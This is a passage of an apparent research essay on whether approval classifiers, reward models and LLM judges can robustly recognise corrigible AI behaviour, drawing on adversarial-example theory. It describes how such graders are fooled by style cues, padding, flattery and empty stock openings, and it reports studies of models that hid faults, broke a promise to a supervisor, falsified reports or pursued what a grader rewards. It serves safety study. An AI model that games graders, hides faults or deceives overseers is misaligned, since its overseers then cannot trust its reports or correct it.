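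They proved that with at least k(ln d)² training examples, which makes it very likely that every cluster is represented, the trained network classifies nearly all new examples correctly. They also proved that if each category has a fair share of the clusters, a change of the order of √(d/k) flips the same network's answer on nearly all new examples, even though a network exists that withstands changes of the order of √d. For data like these, the fourth step of the argument therefore holds for ordinary new cases but not for attacked ones.

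Frei and colleagues also compare the network with the nearest-neighbour rule. If the clusters are tight, both classify new examples correctly, but a much smaller change is enough to fool the network than the nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a change of the order of √d. So the data contained enough information for an old, simple method to classify robustly.

By the 2019 definition, the summed pattern that these networks use is a useful, non-robust feature, because it predicts the label almost perfectly but a modest change reverses it. Yet the individual clusters that make up the pattern are each as clear as they could be, so it is hard to attribute the fragility neatly to a flaw in the data or a flaw in the network.

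The gap between the robustness a classifier could have and the robustness it actually has grows roughly as √k, where k is the number of clusters. This could matter for corrigibility, because a classifier would have to put very different acts in one category, such as admitting to a broken vase, shutting down on request and leaving inspection tools alone. The theorems suggest that a category with many unlike members is at greater risk, however far it lies from its opposite. But they are a loose guide, since large language models have many layers and nobody knows whether the models represent different kinds of behaviour at close to right angles to each other.

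### Changing the labels or the network

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied the training process rather than its limit. In a similar setting with exactly orthogonal clusters, they proved that after a finite number of steps each neuron's weights are close to a multiple of the sum of the cluster centres in one category. The network's accuracy is then nearly perfect on ordinary inputs but nearly zero under a change of order √(d/k).

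They also found that the classifier becomes more robust if the network is trained to tell all k clusters apart and the category is then worked out from the cluster it picks. With these more detailed labels, gradient descent aligns each neuron with the direction of a single cluster, and the resulting classifier withstands changes of the order of √d. The improvement comes from the extra detail in the labels, since the pictures, the gap and the training method are much the same as before.

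The proof assumes that the number of input values grows at least as fast as k¹⁰, which suggests roughly ten billion for k = 10 clusters. The effect seems to hold well outside that condition. It appeared in an artificial dataset with ten clusters and only 3,072 input values. The researchers also merged the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups of five, then trained one ResNet18 on the two group labels and another on the original ten. The one trained on ten labels was more robust at identifying which group a picture belonged to. The same was true for telling odd from even digits on MNIST.

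Detailed labels don't guarantee robustness either. *Feature Averaging* describes a network that classifies every cluster correctly but still mixes in the sum of the features from that cluster's whole category, which leaves it as fragile as before. Gradient descent happens to avoid that solution in this setting, but the detailed labels only make a robust solution easier to reach.

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), by Min and Vidal, gives another remedy by replacing the network's ReLU activation with a polynomial version. On clustered data, each neuron then tends to learn the direction of one cluster, even though the data are labeled only with the two categories. The trained network is robust to changes comparable to the distance between clusters. The same data, with the same gap between classes, can therefore give a fragile or a robust classifier depending only on the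 activation function.

Finer labels are probably the more practical of these ideas for an overseer who wants a classifier of corrigible behaviour. Instead of only marking an action as acceptable or not, she could record why, for instance that the system reported damage or left a monitoring tool alone. She could do this only for actions she understands, and she would still mark the identical vase on the shelf as acceptable.

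## Correlates of overseer approval as non-robust features

A classifier trained on the owner's verdicts would copy her mistake about the identical vase. It could also make its own mistakes, such as approving a record because it has the tone and layout of the ones she usually approves, even though she would reject it if she read it. This second kind of mistake would be the closest counterpart to labelling a photograph of a pig "airliner".

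Developers already train approval classifiers, models that predict whether people would approve of something. The most common kind is the reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers to score new ones. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. They also use language models as judges, instructing them to grade answers directly. Nearly all the evidence on approval classifiers comes from these two kinds of model, and most of it concerns how good an answer is rather than whether a system stayed corrigible.

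### The definitions restated for behaviour

The input x is now a record of what a system did, including its messages, its actions and any report it wrote. The label y is +1 if the overseer approves and −1 if she doesn't. As before, a feature is useful if it predicts the verdict, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change to x.

The set Δ(x) contains every record that an attacker may substitute for x. A record belongs to Δ(x) if it leaves the overseer as well informed as x does, and as able to correct the system or shut it down. After a substitution, y is still the verdict on x.

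Researchers limit the size of the change to a photograph, but size is a poor guide for records. Deleting "not" from "I did not switch off the monitor" reverses the most important fact, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing the facts.

Plausible fragile features include deferential wording, length, a confident tone and the look of a full report, with headings and a list of completed checks. Any of these could predict approval. For instance, a system that reports a fault has more to explain, so honest records may tend to be longer. But a system can pad a record, or write "as you requested" in every message, without disclosing anything more.

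It is hard to decide exactly what belongs in Δ(x). Two extra pages that make the only sentence about a fault easy to miss may leave the overseer less informed, even though every fact is still there. The padding would then be a real change in behaviour, and a good classifier should respond to it.

### Two ways to approve of the wrong behaviour

If a classifier approves a record in which an agent hid a fault, either it predicted the overseer's verdict wrongly, or it predicted correctly and she would have missed the fault.

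| Failure | Classifier | Overseer who sees the same record | Overseer who knows all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile cue | Approves | Rejects | Rejects |
| Misled overseer | Approves | Approves | Rejects |

Only the fragile-cue failure matches the image phenomenon, in which any viewer still sees the pig. In principle, it also has the same remedy. Developers can search for records that the classifier gets wrong, ask the overseer about them and add her verdicts to the training data. If the overseer is misled, this procedure makes the problem worse, because each new verdict reinforces the error. Correcting the error requires information from outside the record, such as a log that the agent can't edit.

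*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, warns that a system trained with a reward model may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it, or may learn to trick the people. The essay adds that methods in which AI helps people judge its behaviour are designed to prevent such tricks, but can't protect against behaviour that fools both the people and the AI helping them.

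Overseers' mistakes can lead the classifier to make mistakes that overseers would not. If confident reports fooled overseers during labelling, then confidence predicts approval in the training data, and the classifier will probably learn to use it. It may later label a confident record as approved even though the record contains a lie too clumsy to fool any overseer.

### A worked example with style cues

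Suppose an overseer has judged many records of an agent's work in which something went wrong, and approved half of them. In 95% of the records, she approved if the agent reported the fault and rejected if it did not. The records also vary in 101 style cues, such as polite phrasing or a summary at the top. The presence or absence of each cue matches her verdict only 60% of the time, and the cues' errors are independent of one another and of the fault report's errors.

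A majority vote of the cues is far more accurate than any one of them. On average 60.6 cues match the verdict, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The vote is right when at least 51 match, a threshold about two standard deviations below the average. The vote therefore matches the verdict about 98% of the time, more often than the fault report does.

Suppose someone rewrites the records so that each cue matches the verdict only 40% of the time. The facts stay the same and about 20 of the 101 cues in each record change, but the vote now matches the verdict only about 2% of the time.

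| Feature | Matches verdict | Usefulness | Matches after rewrite | Usefulness after rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault report | 95% | 0.90 | 95% | 0.90 |
| One style cue | 60% | 0.20 | 40% | −0.20 |
| Vote of 101 cues | 98% | 0.96 | 2% | −0.96 |
| Best combination of all | 99% | 0.99 | 10% | −0.80 |

The last row shows the most accurate classifier possible on ordinary records. It gives the fault report as much weight as about seven style cues (the ratio of ln 19 to ln 1.5), so it goes against the report whenever the style cues that contradict the report outnumber those that agree with it by nine or more. After the rewrite, the misleading cues outnumber the others by about 20 in a typical record.

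Whether an approval classifier is fragile in this way depends heavily on how many independent weak cues its training data contain, and nobody has counted them for real overseers. Real cues overlap, since long reports also tend to have headings. With only 11 independent cues, the vote would match the verdict 75% of the time, and the best classifier would nearly always follow the fault report. The same rewrite would then lower its accuracy only from 95% to 92%.

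The fault report and the verdict disagree in 5% of cases. If these are the overseer's mistakes, a classifier can match her verdicts more than 95% of the time only by learning to predict some of those mistakes. This problem is separate from the fragility that comes from fitting wrong labels too closely.

### Reward models and rewritten answers

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models using a definition of robustness close to the one above. Under that definition, an answer's score should barely change when a rewrite preserves the meaning, and the better of two answers should still score higher when a rewrite affects both equally. The tests started from RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A reward model is right when it scores the better answer higher, so guessing would get 50%.

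One study tested ten leading reward models by applying 28 kinds of change to their inputs, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces. Accuracy dropped substantially across models and changes, in many cases to below 50%, which is worse than chance and therefore the mark of a non-robust feature in the 2019 sense.

In RewardBench's mathematics items, the correct solution always presents its final answer in one format and the incorrect solution in another. The format therefore predicts the label perfectly, although it has nothing to do with the mathematics. Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

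Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. With R for the reward model, x for a prompt and answer, s for the score people gave it and x̃ for the version with a paraphrased answer, training minimises the average of

$$\left(R(x)-s\right)^2+\alpha\left(R(x)-R(\tilde{x})\right)^2$$

The first term rewards agreement with people, and the second, with α set to 10, rewards consistency. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way.

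| Type of item | Standard, original | Standard, changed | Consistent, original | Consistent, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The consistent model loses some accuracy on the original items and, except on safety, gains some on the changed ones. Adversarial training has a similar effect on image classifiers. The training used only paraphrases, but it also helped with kinds of change the model had never seen, such as stray characters. This is encouraging because nobody could list every harmless way to rewrite a record.

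The test is milder in one respect than the attacks on image classifiers, because Wu and colleagues designed the changes by hand and applied the same ones to every model. They expect a targeted search to do more damage.

### Style cues in the training data

The worked example assumed cues that match the verdict 60% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured real cues in a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one answer had a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one answer had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

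The researchers then tested how reward models and language-model judges respond to such cues. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one cue became stronger and the rest stayed about the same. The five cues were length, structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For 100 pairs per cue, three people said which version they preferred.

The models' choices conflicted with the majority of the three people in 39.4% of pairs. Some of that is probably noise in the human judgements, but the errors were also systematic. On average, cue strength correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's choices. This is the fragile-cue failure, since the people and the models judged the same text.

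People liked structure even more when it was the only thing that varied, and reward model scores mostly matched their preferences, so people seem to prefer structure for its own sake. But they liked jargon less in the controlled pairs than in the training data, perhaps because the training answers that contained it had other qualities they liked. A classifier that learned to reward jargon would overrate an ordinary answer if someone added jargon to it.

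Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on new pairs in which the losing answer had an exaggerated cue. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in the RewardBench score. Disagreement over vague answers fell by 22.8 percentage points, but disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. These reward models had already favoured flattery less than people did, so training them against it moved them further from human preferences. Developers who want to remove a fragile cue therefore need to know how much weight people give it.

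### Searching for answers that a reward model overrates

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to run a targeted search for answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores poorly. In tests on three leading reward models, human judges agreed that the highly scored answer was worse than an ordinary one in 79% to 100% of cases. Many of the answers had obvious defects.

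Answers that fooled one reward model seldom fooled another. The method partly guarantees this, because it rewards answers that a second model scores low, much as Nakkiran's disentangled loss rewarded correct answers from other networks. But when the researchers attacked one of two reward models in the Nemotron family, they used an unrelated in-house model as the second scorer, and the answers still didn't fool the other Nemotron model. Most of the reward models' weaknesses therefore look like bugs in the sense of the 2019 debate, rather than patterns that any model would learn from the same human judgements.

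The bugs were fairly easy to fix. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the training data, labelled as rejected, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their search no longer succeeded. Developers could then train a language model against the improved reward model for two to three times as many steps before its answers got worse. The extra robustness didn't reduce accuracy on RewardBench, which rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, but the whole procedure took three times as much computation.

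The search can't find answers that both reward models overrate, so it would probably miss a cue that most models learn from people's choices, such as length. These shared cues are the ones that correspond to useful non-robust features.

### Language-model judges

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, accidentally found a weakness in model judges while training a language model to solve problems. A second model judged each answer by comparing it to a reference solution. Training collapsed when the first model stopped solving problems and wrote only a few stock words used to introduce a solution, and the judge kept marking these correct.

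Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such empty responses to a range of judges. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average and GPT-4o 10% of the time. The rate was below 1% for o1 and Claude 4, the strongest judges in the test, although o1 accepted one of the responses about 11% of the time on a different set. Prompting a judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably lower these rates.

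A person would see at once that these responses contain no answer, so the judges are again failing because they rely on a fragile cue. Real solutions often begin with the same stock words, which may be why the judges treat those words as evidence of a correct answer, but the study doesn't test that explanation. The researchers added 20,000 examples of openings without a solution, marked as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Judges trained on this mix accepted almost none of the empty responses, including ones that had not appeared in training, and agreed with people about as well as before.

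These judges graded answers to problems. Judging an agent's record is closer to what an overseer of a corrigible system would need to do, but there is less evidence about it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that judges overstated an agent's success rate by about 20 percentage points when its written reasoning was confident and strategically framed. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists biases in judges that compare agents, including a preference for longer records and a failure to notice calls to tools that don't exist.

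### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't, can involve either failure. A common explanation is that people reward agreement, so models learn to agree. To test this, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) graded how strongly each answer in three collections of human choices agreed with the user, and recorded whether the user's claim was valid.

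The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

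The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in HH-RLHF it is much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral or personal ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that people may therefore reward agreement for a good reason while the model learns a broader link between agreement and reward. Agreement would then be a non-robust feature. It predicts approval because users are often right, but a system can easily agree with them when they are wrong.

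The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims needs a different explanation. Voters there preferred answers that agreed with the claims, so a classifier that scored agreement highly would predict their votes correctly. This is closer to the misled-overseer failure, although some voters may have known that the claim was wrong and liked the friendlier answer anyway.

Language-model judges can also increase inappropriate agreement. The researchers picked values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, and had the judge turn them into grading criteria. They then trained one copy of a small language model on criteria that emphasised these values and another on criteria that played them down. After 1,000 steps, the first copy agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often. The effect is small, and some randomly chosen values also increased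 inappropriate agreement while others reduced it.

### Models that aim for the grader's verdict

An attacker has to know which cues a classifier responds to, and a system in training can learn this from its rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one model acted on this kind of knowledge. It defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model in training.

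They took several intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented memos, articles and similar documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other on documents with the two preferences reversed. The preferences had to conflict because, if the documents described only the grader, a model that wanted to please its developers might assume they shared the grader's preference and change its behaviour for that reason.

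Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of attempts in which they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
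| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The gap also grew in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports. On neutral questions of coding style, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on, while the balance between users, company leaders and a fictional law changed comparatively little. These results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their method extensively before it worked reliably.

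The study does not directly show either failure. It tested the model that produces the records and never compared a classifier's output with an overseer's judgment. But a model like the late version could exploit both failures. It could supply fragile cues to a grader that responds to them, and it could hide what went wrong from an overseer who approves of anything that looks finished. Højmark and colleagues write that with an imperfect grader, such a model can "pursue what looks correct over what is correct".

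When the late version believed that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time. In those cases, even a perfectly robust classifier that sees only the model's record may be unable to distinguish it from a model that would keep the promise whatever the grader rewards.

### The missing test on corrigibility

No published study appears to have trained a classifier on people's judgements of corrigible and incorrigible behaviour and then tested whether rewriting the records of that behaviour changes its classifications. The studies of reward models and judges show that approval classifiers often rely on fragile cues, but the people in those studies were mostly choosing the better of two answers, not deciding whether a system had kept them informed and in control.

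A direct test would need records of events that the researchers fully understand, such as simulated tasks with a planted fault. The classifier and an overseer would judge each record without further information, and a second person who knew the facts would judge it too. The researchers would then rewrite each record in a different style and collect the verdicts again. If the classifier's verdict changed and the overseer's didn't, the classifier would have relied on a fragile cue. If the classifier and the overseer both approved a record that the informed person rejected, the record would have misled the overseer.

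A fragile cue might still be a bug in one classifier. A fixed-target experiment on records could help to settle this. Researchers would change only the style of each record until a classifier reversed its verdict, then train a new classifier on the altered records, with the reversed verdicts as labels. If the new classifier did well on unaltered records, the style cues would be useful features, not just bugs. A poor result would be harder to interpret because, as in Nakkiran's L-infinity experiment, the new classifier might have learned mostly from the facts even if useful style cues were present.

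## Whether the image results carry over to judging behaviour

Until someone runs such a test, we can ask what made image classifiers fail and whether the same conditions hold for records of behaviour. Four seem to matter:

1. The training data contain many weak cues that predict the label.
2. Training rewards accuracy, whichever cues produce it.
3. A person or a process searches for inputs on which the cues and the true category disagree.
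4. Nobody can specify in advance which changes to an input are harmless.

A classifier becomes fragile when weak cues are available and training doesn't discourage the classifier from using them. Searching for inputs that exploit this fragility produces actual mistakes. Developers can't use standard adversarial training to remove the fragility unless they have a list of changes to the input that shouldn't affect the correct label.

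Classifiers confuse even dogs with aeroplanes, so the clarity of the category is not one of the listed conditions. Clarity does affect some of them, especially the last, because people can label strange cases more reliably when the category is clear.

### Weak cues in records of behaviour

A record of an AI agent's work can run to many thousands of words, which leaves plenty of room for weak cues such as length and jargon. But unlike a small photograph, a text can contain a single sentence that is enough to judge the behaviour. "I switched off the monitor" is far better evidence than the phrasing around it, and a classifier with such a strong cue might seem to gain little from the rest.

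We can check this with the worked example from the previous section, in which the fault report matched the overseer's verdict in 95% of records and rewriting the 101 style cues cut the best classifier's accuracy to 10%. Suppose the overseer were more consistent, so that the report matched 99.9% of verdicts. The best classifier would then give the report as much weight as about 17 style cues, up from seven. But in a typical rewritten record the misleading cues outnumber the others by about 20, so accuracy would still fall to about 41%. The style cues would be worthless only if the report matched every verdict, and even then a classifier trained in the ordinary way might use them.

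Whether the cues are features or bugs, in the sense of the 2019 debate, also affects how much a second, separately trained classifier helps. It will usually catch a mistake caused by a bug in the first classifier, but both will probably make the same mistake if the cause is a pattern in the overseer's verdicts.

Adversarial examples for images seem to normally exploit features, since Nakkiran had to change the standard attack to get examples that were only bugs. If so, people may never intuitively grasp what an ordinary image network relies on, which would be a problem for an overseer who hoped to check an approval classifier by inspecting its reasoning.

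The outlook is probably better for text than for images. Most of the reward-model mistakes that Bukharin and colleagues found did not carry over to a second model, so bugs specific to one model may be more common in text. The cues that models share, such as length and flattery, are also much easier to recognise than a pattern of pixel noise, so developers can at least test for the ones they have thought of.

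### Whether language pretraining supplies a sturdier concept

Training on an overseer's verdicts does not favour a report of a fault over a style cue that predicts the verdicts equally well. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers simply building acceptable behaviour into the ordinary training objective. This gives developers a guarantee about behaviour on average, and only if the cases met in use come from the same distribution as the training cases.

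But developers usually build an approval classifier from a language model that has already learned to predict a vast amount of human writing. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks this matters. In his view, a model has to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on to predict human text. He contrasts this with natural selection, which could not give early humans motives aimed directly at genetic fitness because they had no concept of it.

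Carlsmith writes about the motives of AI systems, but the point applies at least as well to classifiers. Suppose a language model already represents whether the writer of a report is hiding something. If that signal is strong, training would quickly increase its influence, and a few thousand verdicts might be enough to connect it with disapproval. An image classifier trained only on labels starts without any such representation.

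But pretraining also teaches a model about tone, length and layout, since these help to predict text. The classifier therefore starts with good representations of the fragile cues as well as the sturdy one. Reward models built on language models still respond to formatting unrelated to the quality of an answer. Carlsmith notes that knowing a concept is different from being motivated by it. He also cites the many recognisably human concepts that researchers have found inside current models, but warns of serious selection effects in that evidence.

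Pretraining probably improves the odds that a classifier picks up the right concept. The image results offer weak, indirect support for this. Non-robust features learned from labels were much less useful to networks trained without labels, but the comparison was biased towards robust features. To measure the effect of pretraining, researchers could train two classifiers on the same verdicts, one from a pretrained model and one from scratch, match their ordinary accuracy, and compare how their verdicts change when the records are rewritten.

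### What happens when something searches for mistakes

A judge that is right about nearly every natural record can still be unsafe to use in a large search for the highest-scoring plan. Suppose a classifier overrates one record in a million so badly that it scores higher than any honest record. If an agent produces 1,000 candidate plans and carries out the one with the highest score, the chance that it picks an overrated plan is about 0.1%. If it produces ten million, about ten will be overrated on average, and it will almost certainly pick one of them, even though the classifier is just as accurate as before.

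Ordinary testing would give little warning of such errors. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on ten million new ones. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid, and most of the ellipsoid's axes had the wrong length, so parts of the boundary lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one. In those places, the network assigned points that clearly belonged to one sphere to the other. The categories were widely separated and easy to describe, yet the network made errors that random testing missed and a search could find.

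FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* applies this worry to methods for making AI systems safe. Most of them use "helper" models to train or check a main system. The essay rates each method by how able the main system would be to exploit its helper and how much incentive it would have. These are subjective ratings:

| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
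|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model in reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| AI that helps people judge the main system | Medium | High | High |
| Model of human demonstrations to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Tool for auditing the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Reward models are especially vulnerable because training rewards the main system for exploiting them. A system trained to imitate people isn't rewarded for a high score, so its worst likely failure is to copy its examples too closely, but it also can't get much better than the people it copies. An audit is safer because its result isn't officially used in training. But a company is unlikely to abandon an expensive model after one failed check. It will probably adjust the training and run the check again, and each repetition is another chance to produce a model that passes without being safe.

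FAR.AI's best evidence that capable systems stay exploitable comes from the board game Go. Its researchers trained an attacker against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker beat a superhuman version in 97% of games. A later attacker still won 76% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play. The rules of Go settle who has won, so a vague goal did not cause KataGo's weakness. But KataGo chooses moves and does not grade reports, so this is only a loose analogy. FAR.AI's 2023 essay put the chance that nobody would ever solve the robustness problem at 35%.

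### Whether anything has to search

The alignment researcher Alex Turner agrees that no grader of plans will withstand a powerful search, and concludes that developers shouldn't set up such a search. *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* argues against systems that aim to find plans a grader rates highly, including systems directed by an overseer's approval if those systems can take a wide range of actions.

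Turner imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. The child gains by fooling her only in the second case, where her judgement would have to withstand every plan the child could think of. In the first case, the child's idea of hard work may be slightly wrong, perhaps with too much emphasis on grades, but the child isn't looking for ways to exploit the error.

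This is a strong objection to using an approval classifier as an agent's goal. It is less helpful to developers who use the classifier in training, as reward models normally are, because training favours whatever the classifier overrates even if the agent isn't trying to score well. Training is a narrower search than the one Turner fears, since it can reward only behaviour that the agent actually tries. One commenter replied to Turner that his argument applies mainly to simple graders that nobody updates and that face an enormous range of plans. A grader that developers correct often, and use only on fairly ordinary plans, might be much more robust.

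Carlsmith accepts that image classifiers judge pictures in somewhat inhuman ways and are vulnerable to adversarial examples, but points out that they can still be reliable enough for real use, even on inputs unlike their training data. A classifier of cat pictures only has to label enough of the pictures it is actually given correctly, even if its labels would differ from people's on other possible pictures.

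How far this reassures us depends on where the inputs come from. If a classifier reads the logs of a system that has never received feedback from it, the logs are not selected for the classifier's mistakes, and its ordinary error rate is a reasonable guide. Once its scores shape the system's training, the logs gradually become ones it is likely to overrate. The same classifier could therefore be good enough as a monitor but unsafe as a reward model. Developers who want to rely on Carlsmith's argument have a reason to keep at least one classifier out of training altogether, although repeated checks with it would slowly weaken that separation too.

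Both writers are mainly concerned with an agent's own dispositions, which is a separate question. Turner holds that an agent's values can be imperfect and still guide it well, because the agent uses them to choose plans and has no reason to look for plans that would mislead it. Carlsmith wants systems that reject opportunities to escape human control. He thinks they could do so reliably even if their motives were quite inhuman, provided those motives lead to safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs the systems actually meet. He concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict how a system will act in new situations, and calls it extremely dangerous to depend on them in systems smarter than people. If Turner and Carlsmith are right, a concept of corrigibility that would fail as the target of a search might still work inside an agent, though developers would still need a way to judge whether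 training had put it there.

### Adversarial training with no limit on the change

The size of a change to a record is a poor guide to whether the change is harmless, so developers could drop the limit on size, let attackers submit anything, and ask people whether the classifier was wrong.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini, Christiano and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. Each model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers had full access to the model's code and parameters and could submit any picture. An attack succeeded if every human judge agreed that the picture clearly showed one of the two and the model confidently gave the other answer.

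A defence counted as broken after one confident mistake. The rules also required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, to stop models from abstaining every time. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. In a 2023 essay, FAR.AI reported that no effective defence against unrestricted attacks existed outside toy settings.

This scheme needs a clear category. Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably label any picture as one, the other or unclear, and they note that a model free of confident mistakes may be possible only for unambiguous tasks. Judging corrigibility could be such a task if the concept is as crisp as Christiano suspects. He has said that adversarial training requires recognising unacceptable behaviour and finding the inputs that cause it, and he considers recognition easier. The option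 to abstain would also suit an overseer, who could read the doubtful records herself.

A record of behaviour, unlike a photograph of a bird, may not show the judges everything they need. Even a unanimous panel would approve of the identical vase. The scheme therefore needs judges who know what happened, which is hardest to arrange for the strangest records, the ones that matter most.

People can also misjudge a case when they can see all of it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used adversarially trained image classifiers to design small changes to pictures. The changes had an L2 size of up to 30, whereas two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. They altered which category people chose, while random changes of the same size had no effect. The viewers saw each picture for at most 0.8 seconds, so a careful judge might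 do better. Still, a search strong enough to test a robust classifier may also find cases that the people who supply its labels misjudge.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest experiment on text. The researchers trained a classifier to filter out story continuations in which someone gets hurt, a fairly clear category. People then tried to describe injuries it would miss, and the researchers added the successful attempts to the training data. A software tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

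On ordinary text, the failure rate was about 0.003%, close to the smallest the researchers could measure. A person using the tool could still find a new failure in 26 minutes, up from 13 before the adversarial training. That is real progress, but an automated attacker could easily search for far longer. Anyone who reads a passage can also see whether it describes an injury, while an overseer of AI agents might not be able to recognise bad behaviour so easily.

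Some failures may be impossible to find by searching. Christiano gives the example of a system that behaves badly only when it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody can solve, so no attacker could produce the input that triggers the failure. He suggests letting the attacker describe a situation in which the system would fail, instead of producing the exact input. But the description has to be specific enough to be realistic, or training will penalise the system for situations that could never occur.

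### A formal guarantee and the errors it allows

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) replaces the single approval score with five separate ones. In order of priority, they measure whether the agent waits for permission, keeps its off switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and does its task. Each score has a weight, α₁ to α₅, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that no task reward can make up for acting without permission. This is an advantage over a reward model, in which a polished style can compensate for a serious fault. But it only prevents trade-offs between the scores, each of which could still be wrong.

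The abstract states that the guarantee survives if each score is "*learned* to mean-squared error ε", which suggests that good average accuracy is enough. The theorems assume something much stronger. Let U be the true weighted total, Û the learned version and h a history of what happened. For a single decision, Nayebi requires

$$\max_h \left|\hat U(h)-U(h)\right| \le \varepsilon_{\text{model}}$$

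This covers every possible history, including those that never appear in the training data. The probability that the agent acts without permission, shuts itself down unasked, lies or does something irreversible is then at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)$$

The three Δs are safety margins calculated from the weights, and ε_ctrl measures how far the agent's planning falls short of the best possible. (The paper defines that shortfall by the true total, which would assume much of the conclusion, since an agent can plan only with the learned one. The example below sets it to zero and looks only at the effect of learning errors.)

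Suppose the weights are 50, 30, 20, 10 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. With the paper's remaining constant at its most favourable value, the margins are 48, 28 and 8, and their inverses add up to about 0.18. Two learned versions with the same mean-squared error then have very different guarantees:

| Learned total | Mean-squared error | Largest error | Guaranteed limit on failure |
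|---|---|---|---|
| Off by 0.1 on every history | 0.01 | 0.1 | 7% |
| Off by 100 on one history in a million, otherwise exact | 0.01 | 100 | None |

For the second version, the formula gives a "probability" of about 73, which rules out nothing. We would get an error of 100 if the learned model scored acting without permission as if it were waiting for permission. Adversarial examples expose this kind of rare, large error in image classifiers, and average accuracy on ordinary data can't rule it out.

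Nayebi describes the remaining work as "the ordinary ML task of data coverage and generalization". That is accurate, but image classifiers have been failing at it since 2013. The scores the paper proposes could be fragile in similar ways. For example, a truthfulness score based on checking statements against retrieved documents might favour statements that merely resemble the documents.

The theorem for agents that make many decisions again limits the error on every history. It also requires each margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), which is hard to meet. Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values each step relative to the one before, and S is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible weighted task score. The third margin is always smaller than α₄, and S is always larger than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent would value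 each step less than a ninth as much as the one before, whereas long tasks usually need γ close to 1.

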